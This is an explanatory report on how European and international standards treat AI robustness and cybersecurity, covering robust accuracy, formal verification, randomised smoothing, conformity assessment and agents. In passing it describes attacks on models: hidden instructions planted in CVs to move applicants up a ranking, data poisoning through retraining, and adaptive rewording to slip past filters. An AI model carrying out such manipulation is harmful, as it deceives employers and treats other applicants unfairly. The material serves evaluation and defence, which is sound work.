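The term **adversarial attack** may cause more trouble. ETSI defines it broadly and includes data poisoning, while CEN-CENELEC's draft limits it to attacks that rely on adversarial examples and treats poisoning as a separate problem. If a contract requires "testing against adversarial attacks", a provider used to the CEN-CENELEC draft might test only altered CVs, while an employer that has read ETSI's EN 304 223 expects tests for poisoned data as well.

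ETSI's definition of an **AI system** is also wider than the AI Act's. It covers engineered systems that generate outputs such as decisions for human-defined objectives, even if they don't infer anything. A loan program that applies a few hand-written rules could qualify under ETSI's definition but probably not under the Act's.

ETSI counts mitigation as part of **risk assessment**, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 treats risk assessment and risk treatment as separate steps. A firm that has listed and ranked its risks has finished its assessment under ISO/IEC 27001, but not under ETSI's EN 304 223.

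### Where the demands conflict

The most serious difference is whose losses count. ETSI tells System Operators to choose controls in line with their "corporate risk tolerance" and to consider the cost. An employer might decide that a few unfair rankings would cost less than paying a person to check every shortlist. The applicants would bear most of the harm but have no say in how much risk the employer accepts.

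The risk management draft that accompanies prEN 18282 excludes risks to organisations, so the provider of a high-risk system cannot use its own risk tolerance to justify weak protection. The provider can follow both approaches if it first meets the limit based on harm to people, and then uses its own tolerance to decide whether to do more.

The documents also differ on what a provider should do when a system changes. ETSI's EN 304 223 only recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing its security again. The CEN-CENELEC standard has a subclause on which life-cycle events trigger tests. A provider that skipped the tests after a major update might conform to EN 304 223 but not to the CEN-CENELEC standard.

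ETSI allows training data that does not come from public sources to be present only in the training and development environments. This is hard to apply to systems that learn in use, because recruiters' choices originate in the live system, and ETSI expects some systems to learn continuously. A sensible reading is that the provider may collect the choices in the live system but must move them to a separate environment before using them for training.

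### What the published crosswalks settle

There are several partial crosswalks, which match the parts of one document to those of another so that a firm can see which work it can reuse.

In EN 304 223, ETSI maps its five phases to the life-cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI. It also lists related documents at the start of most principles. For the principle on threats and risks, these include ISO/IEC 27001, ENISA's 2023 framework and NIST's taxonomy. Readers can use the references to find more detail, but not to tell whether following one document satisfies another. ETSI cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, which NIST had replaced nine months before EN 304 223 came out.

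NIST's outline is more precise because it links individual controls to attack identifiers. Two of its 11 worked examples, minimum access rights and threat modelling, carry the identifier for data poisoning. Some of the links look unfinished. For example, the control for detecting denial-of-service attacks is linked to model extraction but not to energy-latency attacks, which exhaust a system's computing resources. Mass queries are a sign of both, so the provider should check for both.

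The identifiers may also change. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has listed an error on the page where the index of attacks begins. NIST describes the correction as a potential future update.

NIST (2025) has also considered mapping SP 800-53 to its guidance on secure AI development and on the misuse of powerful models, but said the resources for this were pending.

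None of these crosswalks maps EN 304 223 to prEN 18282, the comparison a European provider needs most. Such a table could settle simple questions, like whether one record of training data sources would satisfy both standards. It could also help readers avoid confusing the two meanings of "adversarial attack". Showing that a test result accepted under one standard is good enough for the other would be much harder, because EN 304 223 has no pass marks to compare.

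## Can robustness be measured well enough to set a pass mark?

An assessor can apply a pass mark only if people agree on what to measure. In 2023, Bezombes and colleagues noted for ENISA that existing standards seemed to lack metrics for robustness. Researchers commonly use robust accuracy to measure how well a classifier withstands deliberately altered inputs. It works well for comparing models, but the result depends on several choices the tester makes.

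### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change allowed within a stated distance. Suppose the tester has *n* photographs and allows any change *δ* whose size is at most *ε*. A photograph *x* with the correct label *y* counts as a success only if the model *f* gives that label for every permitted change:

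robust accuracy = (number of photographs where *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* of size at most *ε*) / *n*

Suppose the firm with the car-damage classifier tests it on 1,000 photographs. The classifier labels 950 correctly before any are altered, so its "clean" accuracy is 95%. If 550 keep the correct label whatever an attacker does within the permitted distance, its robust accuracy is 55%. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), instead uses the misclassification rate, which here is 45%.

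Robust accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can try every change an attacker might make. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a tester using one attack finds harmful changes for 250 of those 950. The tester might report a robust accuracy of 70%, but that is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. Mathematical proofs give a lower limit. If the tester can prove that no harmful change exists for 300 of the 950, the true figure is between 30% and 70%.

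Even a correct figure for robust accuracy can be misleading. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Because melanoma is rare, a system that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Its robust accuracy would also be about 99.8%, because no alteration to the input could change its answer. A pass mark for robust accuracy alone could therefore let a useless product through.

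### Three choices behind one percentage

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when the tester allows no change to the input, and it can only stay the same or fall as the tester allows bigger changes. The simple cat-and-dog classifier described earlier has 150,528 pixel values, each weighted +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who may change every value by 0.001 can move the total by about 1.5, so a cat photograph with a total of 2 keeps its label. At 0.002 per value, the total can fall by about 3, to below zero, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. No person would notice either change, but a tester who allowed 0.001 would record a success for the classifier, and one who allowed 0.002 would record a failure.

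The **norm** is the rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.01 has an L∞ size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9. A sticker that turns 15 values from 0 to 1 also has an L2 size of about 3.9, but its L∞ size is 1, a hundred times larger.

A firm that tested only small L∞ changes would therefore learn little about robustness to stickers. Neither norm suits rotation, since turning a photograph of a car by two degrees changes many pixel values a lot, even though anybody would still recognise the car.

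The score also depends on the attack method and on what the attacker knows. ISO/IEC's draft mentions two methods for an attacker who knows the model's weights. The Fast Gradient Sign Method takes one step, changing every value in the image by *ε* in the direction that increases the model's error. Projected Gradient Descent takes many smaller steps, recomputing the direction after each one and pulling the image back whenever it leaves the permitted distance. It usually finds more errors, so the robust accuracy is lower. The draft allows either method, so a provider could choose the weaker one to get a better score. An attacker who can only send queries will usually find fewer errors than either method does.

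Researchers call these assumptions together the threat model. A robust accuracy of 60% means very little without one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, makes results comparable by fixing the threat model. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The attacker knows the model and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reported a model with about 94% accuracy on unaltered images and 74% under attack, a record at the time. An ordinary model with similar accuracy on unaltered images typically scores close to zero under attack.

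Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90% as models and datasets grew. People also scored no higher than about 90% on the altered pictures, because some of the permitted changes had produced images that no longer matched their labels. A standard that demanded 95% accuracy against changes of this size would therefore require systems to give the original label for some pictures it no longer fits.

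### The three families of methods

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", so the series covers both accidents and attacks. The first part also sorts methods for assessing robustness into three families, two of which have their own part in the series.

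| Part | Methods | Type of document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24029-1 | Overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods | Technical report | Published in March 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Formal | International Standard | Published in August 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Statistical | Draft International Standard | Still in development in June 2026 |

National members had until 27 April 2026 to vote on the third part, according to ETUC. By June, ISO/IEC had recorded the close of voting but had not published the standard.

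**Statistical methods** measure performance on a set of test data. In the simplest version, the tester compares results under normal and changed conditions. If the car classifier is right on 95% of daylight photographs and 89% of photographs taken in rain, its accuracy drops by 6 percentage points. Under ISO/IEC's draft, the system counts as robust to rain if the drop is below a threshold the organisation sets. This classifier would pass with a threshold of 8 points but fail with one of 5.

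Measuring robustness only by the drop in accuracy favours mediocre systems. A classifier that scores 70% in daylight and 68% in rain loses only 2 points, but an insurer would be better off with one that loses more points and still scores higher in both conditions.

If the firm has only 200 photographs of cars in the rain, sampling error means that a score of 89% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 85% and 93%. The true drop could be anywhere from 2 to 10 points. Halving that uncertainty would take about 800 photographs. A standard therefore has to specify whether the measured score or the whole plausible range must meet the pass mark.

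Other statistical methods estimate how often failures occur. If 3,000 random variations of a photograph cause no error, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such variations would cause one. This is useful evidence about accidental errors, but it is weak for attacks.

ISO/IEC's draft also covers organisational safeguards. If the car firm's system is meant to pass blurred photographs to a person, the tester can measure how reliably it recognises them. For systems that keep learning, the draft requires tests on both the old and the new data. The CV ranker's provider retrains its model every month, so it would have to check that learning from this month's applicants had not made the model worse at judging last month's.

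**Formal methods** can prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined range, whereas BSI explains that testing every input one by one is "not tractable".

**Empirical methods** include field trials, testing after the event, and benchmarking. The car firm could let two insurers use the classifier for a month and have experienced assessors review its decisions. The assessors might notice problems that nobody had thought to test, such as errors caused by snow on a bonnet. But ISO/IEC warns that such results may not be reproducible, because they include subjective judgement. Two groups of assessors could reach different conclusions about the same system.

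Each family gives only a partial answer, so ISO/IEC's overview describes testers combining them. It also sets out a typical workflow, in which the tester states the goals, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and decides whether the system has met the goals. If it has not, the tester returns to an earlier step and may change the metrics. This can be justified, for example when a metric turns out to be unsuitable, but a provider could also keep changing the metric until its system passed.

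### What a formal proof proves

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes formal verification in three steps. The tester expresses the network as a mathematical function, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and runs a program that tries to prove it. For the car classifier, the requirement might be that a particular photograph keeps the label "repair" when rotated by up to 5 degrees. The program can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

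Inconclusive results are common because exact proofs can take too long. Many networks use units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. If the permitted changes to the input could make a unit's number either positive or negative, an exact method may have to consider both cases. With 50 such units, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. A computer checking a billion per second would need 13 days. With 100 units, it would need about 40 trillion years. Good solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units, and modern networks have far more than 100.

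Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead of exact values, but these ranges can be too wide. Suppose an input *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes *a* = *x*, another computes *b* = *x* − 0.1, and the network outputs "repair" if *a* − *b* is positive. The difference is always 0.1, so the output is always "repair". But a program that handles each unit separately calculates only that *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. From these ranges, it calculates that the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.3. That range includes negative numbers, so the program cannot prove that the output is always "repair". In a deep network, this imprecision can build up from layer to layer.

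Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, are especially hard to verify. In their self-attention layers, the effect of each word depends on the other words, so a verification program cannot analyze the parts of a sentence independently.

Most proofs are also local, so a proof for one photograph of a scratched door gives no guarantee for the next photograph. Global proofs cover all possible inputs, but somebody has to describe those inputs in meaningful terms. This is feasible for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities that defines every realistic photograph of a damaged car.

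### A certificate with a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out randomised smoothing, a method that avoids much of this difficulty because it needs only the network's outputs. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than an attacker's small change to the image, so the change can alter only a limited share of the labels.

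The certified radius *R* is the L2 size of change below which the most common label cannot change:

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its strength. *pA* is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *pB* is an upper limit on the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of a bell curve lies.

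With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*pA*) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) is about −1.28. The difference is about 2.56, and multiplying it by *σ*/2, or 0.25, gives a radius of about 0.64. More noise would increase the radius if the votes stayed equally clear, but it also makes images harder to recognise.

A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, each value can change by only about 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Changing every value by 0.01 would be about six times more than the certificate covers.

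Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes with an L2 size below 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test images, the smoothed model gave the right label and no change below that size could alter it.

The certificate also leaves out several things that matter to a buyer:

- It shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. A scratched car wrongly labelled "write-off" can have a large radius.
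- It gives no guarantee against bigger changes, including most rotations and stickers, even if they look harmless to a person.
- It applies to the smoothed system. A firm that switches off the noise to save time loses the guarantee.
- It rests on sampling, so there is a small chance that it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image to keep that chance at 0.1%, which would be expensive for a busy service.

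A certificate of robustness to small alterations doesn't protect the training data or stop a competitor from copying the model. A standard could reasonably accept the certificate as evidence about such alterations, but not as evidence that a system meets the whole of Article 15(5).

### Language models and attackers who adapt

Slightly brightening a pixel makes a small change to an image, but text has no equivalent. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding a paragraph may leave it intact. A tester could count changed letters or words, but a recruiter may miss even a long instruction hidden in a CV, so the count wouldn't show whether a person would notice the change.

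ISO/IEC's draft includes a method called CheckList, in which the tester makes simple changes to text and checks the effect on the output. The tester might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address and check that the output stays the same. Adding a cheerful phrase should not make a program that judges the mood of a text more confident that the text is negative. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they mostly imitate accidents and clumsy users.

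International standards work on language models is still at an early stage. In its February 2026 newsletter, ETUC reported that ISO/IEC had approved a new project, 26200, on evaluating large language models. It will define testing methods and criteria for assessing performance, and outline security considerations. A separate ISO/IEC document on evaluating language-processing systems had also been approved, with comments still to resolve. It covers how to choose, apply and interpret evaluation methods, including quantitative metrics.

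Testers of attacks on language models often report the share of attempts that succeed, but an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once depends heavily on how many attempts are allowed. If a hidden instruction fools the CV ranker 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an applicant who can try 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider could truthfully report either number. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts are permitted, and the result should include the limit on queries per account.

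Defences that passed fixed tests have repeatedly failed once attackers studied the defence and adapted to it. If a filter blocks a list of known hidden instructions, for example, an attacker can look for wording that is not on the list. The original test result was correct, but only for attackers who did not adapt.

A standard that names only particular attacks will become easier to pass and less informative as providers prepare for them. It would be better to require testers to design at least one attack against the specific defence, spend a minimum amount of time and computing power on it, and record what they tried. If they fail, the result shows only that this team did not succeed with these resources, which an assessor can compare with those of a likely attacker. Such adaptive tests are less reproducible than a fixed list because one team may be more inventive than another. A standard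 can use both, with the fixed tests for comparison and the adaptive ones for a more realistic view of the risk.

### Why the European drafts prescribe a process

JTC 21 originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in prEN 18229-2. The working group had a final version in early 2026 and was about to send it to the Commission for a check before the public enquiry. The subject of this second part has since changed to transparency, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The first part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), now covers only logging and went to public enquiry in May.

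Accuracy and robustness are now separate projects. DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. If JTC 21 follows the AI Act's terms, Part 5 will cover accidents and leave attacks to prEN 18282.

The cybersecurity draft reached public enquiry 19 months after its project started. At that pace, the robustness draft would reach public enquiry in March 2028, three months after Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment systems. It will probably move faster, since the experts can reuse text from the cybersecurity draft.

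The new drafts are unlikely to contain many numbers. CEN-CENELEC describes Part 4 as providing "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" without being specific to any sector. A document that covers every sector can require providers to choose suitable metrics, but it can hardly set one error rate for all of them. The committee's draft on computer vision, prEN 18281, is narrower, but CEN-CENELEC says it also concentrates on how to select, apply and interpret evaluation methods.

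Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the original accuracy and robustness standard to support "procedural compliance" and leave the hardest choices to providers and, ultimately, enforcement authorities. One reason is that European standards bodies usually avoid difficult questions of values, and setting a threshold means deciding how much harm is tolerable. They also point out that high-risk uses vary widely and that scientists lack a consensus on acceptable error rates in different fields. The paper analyses accuracy, but these reasons apply at least as strongly to robustness against attacks, where the tester also has to choose a threat model.

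A required process can still constrain providers. Under ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods, an organisation must set its threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the context and good practice, and justify it in writing. It must also test disturbances separately and in meaningful combinations, such as rain with poor light. However, a provider that sets no threshold at the start may choose one later in development, after measuring baseline performance. If its first model loses 12 points in the rain, the provider may be tempted to accept a loss of 15.

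### The case for and against a number

Supporters of numerical pass marks can point out that the short subclause on acceptance criteria in CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft may leave each provider to set its own limit. A common pass mark would give small firms certainty and let buyers compare products. It would also protect people who have no influence over the provider's choice of limit, such as rejected job applicants.

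Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for the AI Act's accuracy requirement. In their melanoma example, the accuracy required of the same software depends on its use. A system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups of high-risk patients should perform better than dermatologists do, but a lower level may be enough for one that only helps family doctors decide whom to refer. Even "as good as a doctor" is ambiguous, because it could mean an average doctor or the best one.

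The kind of error also matters. A dishonest claimant wants the car classifier to change "repair" to "write-off", not the reverse, but robust accuracy counts both errors. A classifier could therefore have a respectable overall score and still be easy to fool into labelling a repairable car a write-off.

Providers could also game the standard. If it specified 8 brightness steps and the L∞ norm, they could train their models for exactly that test and neglect rotations, stickers and larger changes. Such training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so customers might get worse results because of a limit that a committee chose for convenience.

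These are strong arguments against a single pass mark for all high-risk systems, but weaker ones against pass marks for a narrow use, where experts know the likely attackers and the consequences of each error. They also do not justify letting providers choose the test. A standard can fix the minimum attack strength, number of attempts, sample size and method of reporting uncertainty without deciding how many errors are acceptable in every hospital and personnel office.

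A pass mark works better as a minimum than as proof of security. If a simple attack fools a classifier on half of the test photographs, an assessor can confidently reject the product, because a stronger attack can only lower the score. If the simple attack fails, the assessor learns much less, because a stronger one might still succeed.

A committee for medical imaging could use this asymmetry by requiring a skin cancer system to still detect a minimum share of melanomas in blurred photographs, and a separate minimum share in photographs that an attacker has altered. It would also have to set a minimum specificity, the share of healthy moles that the system correctly clears, because otherwise a system that labelled every mole a melanoma would pass. The committee could raise these minimums or strengthen the attacks as research progresses. A provider that met the current minimums would still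 have to show that its system's remaining errors were acceptable for the patients concerned.

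## Who checks that an AI system complies?

The provider of a CV ranker checks its own product for compliance with the AI Act. The Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk, but it does not require anyone outside the company to examine them before employers use them. Some other high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

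### Which systems take which route

The *Article 43* page on the European Commission's AI Act help site gives the original rules. The European Union rewrote the part on regulated products in July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | What harmonised standards change |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, exam scoring and most other stand-alone uses | The provider | Nothing about the route, though they make compliance easier to show |
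| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body | The provider can assess itself only if it has applied them |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires | They can let some manufacturers avoid a notified body |

Standards make the biggest difference to who checks compliance when the system is biometric. For example, a firm that sells software for reading shoppers' moods from their faces must use a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or if it has applied only part of a standard. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body must check the restricted part.

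A finished cybersecurity standard may therefore not be enough for this firm. On a strict reading, the firm needs standards that cover all the requirements on high-risk systems, and JTC 21 started its separate robustness standard only in August 2026. Every month of delay makes it more likely that biometric providers will all need a notified body at the same time.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, they can skip it only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems.

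An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the law covering its product requires third-party assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, object that relying on product law this way neglects AI-specific risks. Legislators often wrote those laws with older dangers in mind, such as a falling lift. A component that is easy to fool could therefore fall outside Article 15 because its product never needed third-party assessment.

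### What each assessment involves

Annex VI of the Act sets out internal control, the self-assessment procedure. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and verifies that its design and development process matches that documentation.

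None of these steps requires a new test. The CV ranker's compliance team could read that 12 of 200 CVs with hidden instructions (6%) reached the shortlist, see that this is below the 10% limit its colleagues chose, and approve the system.

Annex VII, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a notified body to audit the quality management system and review the documentation, and allows it to examine the training and test data. The body can also demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

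A notified body can demand access to the model itself only after exhausting other reasonable ways to verify compliance. This protects trade secrets, but an assessor who can only send queries may overestimate how well the system resists attack.

The market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. It would then supervise systems that it had approved, so it might be reluctant to admit that it had missed a weakness.

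A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes that a learning system makes after release do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the original documentation. Without this exception, the CV ranker's provider would need 12 assessments a year. But the recruitment agency's false choices enter the model through the same planned retraining, so a poisoned model could reach employers without a new assessment.

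ETSI argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that keep changing. Its specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out a method for automated, ongoing assessment. The provider could run its poisoning tests after every retraining and block a model that fails. But automation helps only with problems that somebody has decided to measure. An agency that promotes a few candidates may barely affect the average results, so a test that measures only averages could miss it.

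### The certificate that could replace part of the assessment

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme. This applies only to the requirements the certificate covers, and only if the Commission has already published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal.

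The schemes, which ENISA prepares, can use one or more of the three assurance levels in the 2019 Cybersecurity Act:

- **Basic** covers known, basic risks. The assessor at least reviews the technical documentation. A scheme may also let manufacturers assess themselves and issue a "statement of conformity".
- **Substantial** covers attackers with limited skills and resources. The assessor checks that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and tests whether its security functions work properly.
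- **High** covers skilled, well-funded attackers who use state-of-the-art methods. The assessor also carries out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

Article 42 accepts statements of conformity as well as certificates, so a provider could gain the presumption of conformity at the basic level without involving anyone else.

The substantial level would be hard to apply to AI. A router manufacturer can patch known vulnerabilities and show that they are gone, but the maker of the car-damage classifier cannot do the same for adversarial examples. A scheme for AI would need a different test, perhaps a maximum success rate for a specified attack.

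The EU has no cybersecurity certification scheme for AI systems yet. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* reported in January 2026 that the EU had formally adopted only one certification scheme since 2019. That scheme uses the Common Criteria, the evaluation method in ISO/IEC 15408. During 2026, ENISA consulted on draft schemes for digital identity wallets (Digital Watch, *ENISA launches consultation on EU digital wallet certification*) and managed security services (MLex, *Consultation open on EU cybersecurity certification scheme for managed services*, 2026). There is no clear public record of the Commission asking ENISA for an AI scheme.

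A manufacturer could submit a product that contains AI for evaluation under the Common Criteria scheme, but the evaluation covers only the security properties that the manufacturer specifies. If a face-recognition camera's specification mentions encryption but not disguises, the certificate doesn't show whether printed glasses can fool the camera.

The proposed reform of the Cybersecurity Act is unlikely to help soon. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) describes a new type of scheme for an organisation's "cyber posture", which would assess how a company manages its risks. Article 42 concerns certified AI systems, so a certificate for the company probably would not qualify. Even if the Commission requested an AI scheme in December 2026 and ENISA took the 12 months the reform would allow, the draft would not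 be ready until December 2027, the month Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment systems.

### Taking one ETSI requirement through an assessment

ETSI plans a more specific method in TS 104 216, its guide to assessing systems against EN 304 223. In January 2026, techUK described the guide as still in development. EN 304 223 shows what an assessor would have to examine, and the work varies greatly between provisions.

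An assessor can do some checks in minutes. ETSI requires Developers to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, so the assessor can look for it on the company's website. The many AI vendors without a reporting channel would presumably fail this check. Developers must also release a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, for each model component they make available to others. The assessor can download the component, compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

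Other checks take longer. An organisation needs a tested plan for handling AI security incidents, so the assessor would ask for records of the tests and perhaps interview staff who took part.

ETSI already has an assessment method for consumer devices, such as smart speakers. The manufacturer states which provisions its device meets and describes how. A test laboratory then checks whether the description satisfies each provision and whether the device matches the description. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explores the parallels with the AI Act.

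The same approach would work for ETSI's requirement that Developers document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. Suppose the CV ranker's provider trained the model on 100,000 job advertisements from the web. The assessment could go as follows:

1. The provider states that the requirement applies and hands over its data records.
2. The assessor checks whether the records cover all three points. "Various job sites" would be a poor answer to where the data came from.
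3. The assessor picks advertisements at random from the actual training files and looks for each one in the records.
4. The assessor asks an engineer to find every advertisement from one website, as the provider would have to do after a report of poisoning.
5. The assessor records a pass or a fail, with the evidence.

If 2% of the advertisements have no recorded origin, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of including none of those. A sample of 150 reduces that chance to about 5%. Two assessors who follow the same steps could therefore reach different verdicts unless the method fixes the sample size and the number of gaps allowed.

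A pass would show that the provider knows where its data came from, which is different from showing that the data is clean.

### Are there enough qualified assessors?

Some of the standards for assessors that Bezombes and colleagues called for in 2023 now exist. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2025), a technical report for certification bodies, testing laboratories and regulators, connects AI assessment to the general standards for these organisations.

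ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for certifying management systems, including what auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. This should make it harder for a firm with no AI expertise to sell quick certificates. But these auditors assess how a company manages AI, which they can do well without knowing how to construct an adversarial example. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 also does not make an organisation a notified body.

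There is no reliable public count of the notified bodies designated under the AI Act. A country must appoint a notifying authority before its testing companies can apply for designation, and Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in doing so. The Future of Life Institute tracks appointments of national authorities, but still described its list as a work in progress in June 2026.

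The July amendment is meant to speed up designation. A testing company that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application if the product law allows it. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in those products, if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

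According to a recital, the temporary power should last for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Oddly, it would then end about six months before the AI rules for these products start to apply. The article itself sets only a deadline for applications. If authorities follow the recital, the arrangement will help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but not those who wait until August 2028.

The amendment also introduces codes that show which systems each notified body is qualified to assess. The codes cover product laws, three types of biometric system and technologies such as image processing or generative AI, but none covers security testing. A body with the image-processing code might be excellent at measuring diagnostic accuracy but have little experience of attacks, and a manufacturer could not tell this from the code.

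The shortage of assessors has probably eased less than the shortage of written guidance for them. The Commission's *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026) still lists a call for an EU capacity to evaluate AI models as a task for 2027, under the heading of nurturing "homegrown expertise".

### What trial assessments could show

The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The authority then reports on the results, and notified bodies must take the report into account. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to get at least one sandbox running, so the sandboxes may produce few findings before the rules on recruitment systems apply. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a *Conformity assessment guideline* that explains the procedures to providers, including what to do after a substantial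 modification, but guidance of this kind cannot be used to judge how reliable the assessments are.

A sandbox could test that by giving the same CV-ranking system to several notified bodies and to the provider's own compliance team. The authority could secretly plant a few weaknesses, such as a file reader that passes on invisible text, and count how many each team found. If the notified bodies disagreed with each other as much as with the provider, outside assessment would be less useful than its supporters assume.

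### Self-assessment or an outside test?

Self-assessment is usually cheaper and faster than assessment by a notified body, which charges for its time and has to learn how the product works. The provider's engineers already know the system, don't have to wait for an appointment, and can release a security fix the same day. If there are too few notified bodies, small firms could wait months while larger competitors with long-standing contracts go first.

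The provider also has reasons to be honest. It is legally responsible for its declaration of conformity, and a false one can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for smaller firms). But an authority first has to discover that the declaration is false. Rejected applicants rarely learn this, so few will complain.

Outside assessors are more independent, though not completely. The provider pays the notified body and can normally choose which one to use, so it may prefer one with a reputation for leniency. The law requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess, and authorities can withdraw their designation. These rules should deter obvious favouritism, but may do little to stop an assessor from giving up the search for vulnerabilities after the first attack fails.

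For the CV ranker, the best arrangement would probably combine the two. The provider could keep assessing its own records and management, while an independent team tested the system by attacking it before release and after major changes. Outsiders would then do the testing, where the provider's optimism does the most harm, without having to review every document. Neither EN 304 223 nor the AI Act's internal control procedure requires the provider to hire such a team.

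Article 43 lets the Commission extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to recruitment and other stand-alone uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The Commission currently has little evidence on internal control, and the shortage of notified bodies is a good reason to wait. Requiring only an independent attack test would need far fewer assessors than requiring a full assessment of every system that ranks CVs.

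## Do the standards fit general-purpose models and AI agents?

An independent team can test a CV ranker by attacking it because everyone agrees what the system is for. If a sentence hidden in a CV moves the applicant up the list, the attack has worked. A large language model has no single purpose, since the same model can rank CVs, write code and answer customers. Companies also increasingly build these models into AI agents, which are systems in which a model pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as sending an email or changing a database entry.

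### Many uses and many tools

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for, and the use of a general-purpose product can change quickly. Suppose an employer buys an AI office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then be responsible for data poisoning in a model that it cannot retrain and whose training data it has never seen.

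Agents are also harder to test. The CV ranker produces a score, but a recruitment agent might read emails, search the applicant database, book interviews and send replies. If it has 20 tools and takes five actions in a row, there are 3.2 million possible sequences, not counting variations in the emails' content. The agent's provider can test the most likely sequences, but the developer of the underlying model can't, because it doesn't know which tools its customers will connect.

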